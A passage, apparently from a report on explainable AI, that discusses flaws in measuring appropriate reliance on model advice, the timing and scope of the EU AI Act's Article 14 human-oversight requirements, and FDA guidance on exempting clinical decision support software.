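The measure of appropriate reliance has its own weaknesses. Suppose the true age is 210 days, the person first says 200 and the model says 225. The model is further from the truth, so by this definition a person who moves to 210 has over-relied, even though the new estimate is exactly right. The definition also counts a move of one day the same as a move of 20. And when the model is usually better than the person, someone who always moves towards it will score well without using any judgement. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people move towards the model when it is closer to the truth and how often they resist when it isn't.

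The study is not quite application-grounded. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, so none of them was used to judging age by eye. They may have relied on the model more than they would in their ordinary work.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

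These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the new date for systems used in areas such as credit assessment and critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system on the market by its deadline generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

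Many energy forecasts may fall outside the requirements. In critical infrastructure, the Act covers safety components, and the 2026 regulation excludes systems that serve only efficiency or performance. A load forecast used to buy electricity cheaply would probably not count as a safety component, but a model meant to prevent dangerous equipment failures might.

Article 14 requires a provider to make correct interpretation possible, but not to compare the decisions people make with and without the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues object that the Act assumes interpretation tools will improve oversight, even though explanations seemed to make some clinicians in their study less accurate. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying these requirements, and could use the guidelines to ask for such a comparison.

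The US FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026) explains when software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends telling them which data the software used, how its developers built and tested it, and which of the patient's data are missing or unusual. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this condition partly because users can't see which variables influenced the recommendation.

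But a good explanation can't exempt most models that read medical signals, because the exemption also requires that the software not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. The guidance counts repeated measurements from a monitor as a pattern. Software is therefore a device if it looks for abnormal rhythms in an ECG, monitors hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration, or uses repeated blood tests over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally don't form a pattern. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes this wording as a clarification of the 2022 version rather than a real change.

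Urgent alerts don't qualify for the exemption either, even if they use no continuous signal. A sepsis alarm, for example, is a device even if it explains the alert. The FDA reasons that people have too little time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

The guidance doesn't require evidence that an explanation changes decisions, even for software whose exemption depends on providing one. It says only that developers may need to do usability testing in some cases, and it doesn't set out what evidence the makers of regulated devices must provide. Strong and colleagues note that separate FDA principles emphasise the performance of the human and the AI as a team. However, testing the team with the complete product would not show what the explanation contributed. A hospital could find out by making a trial with and without the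 explanation a condition of buying the system.
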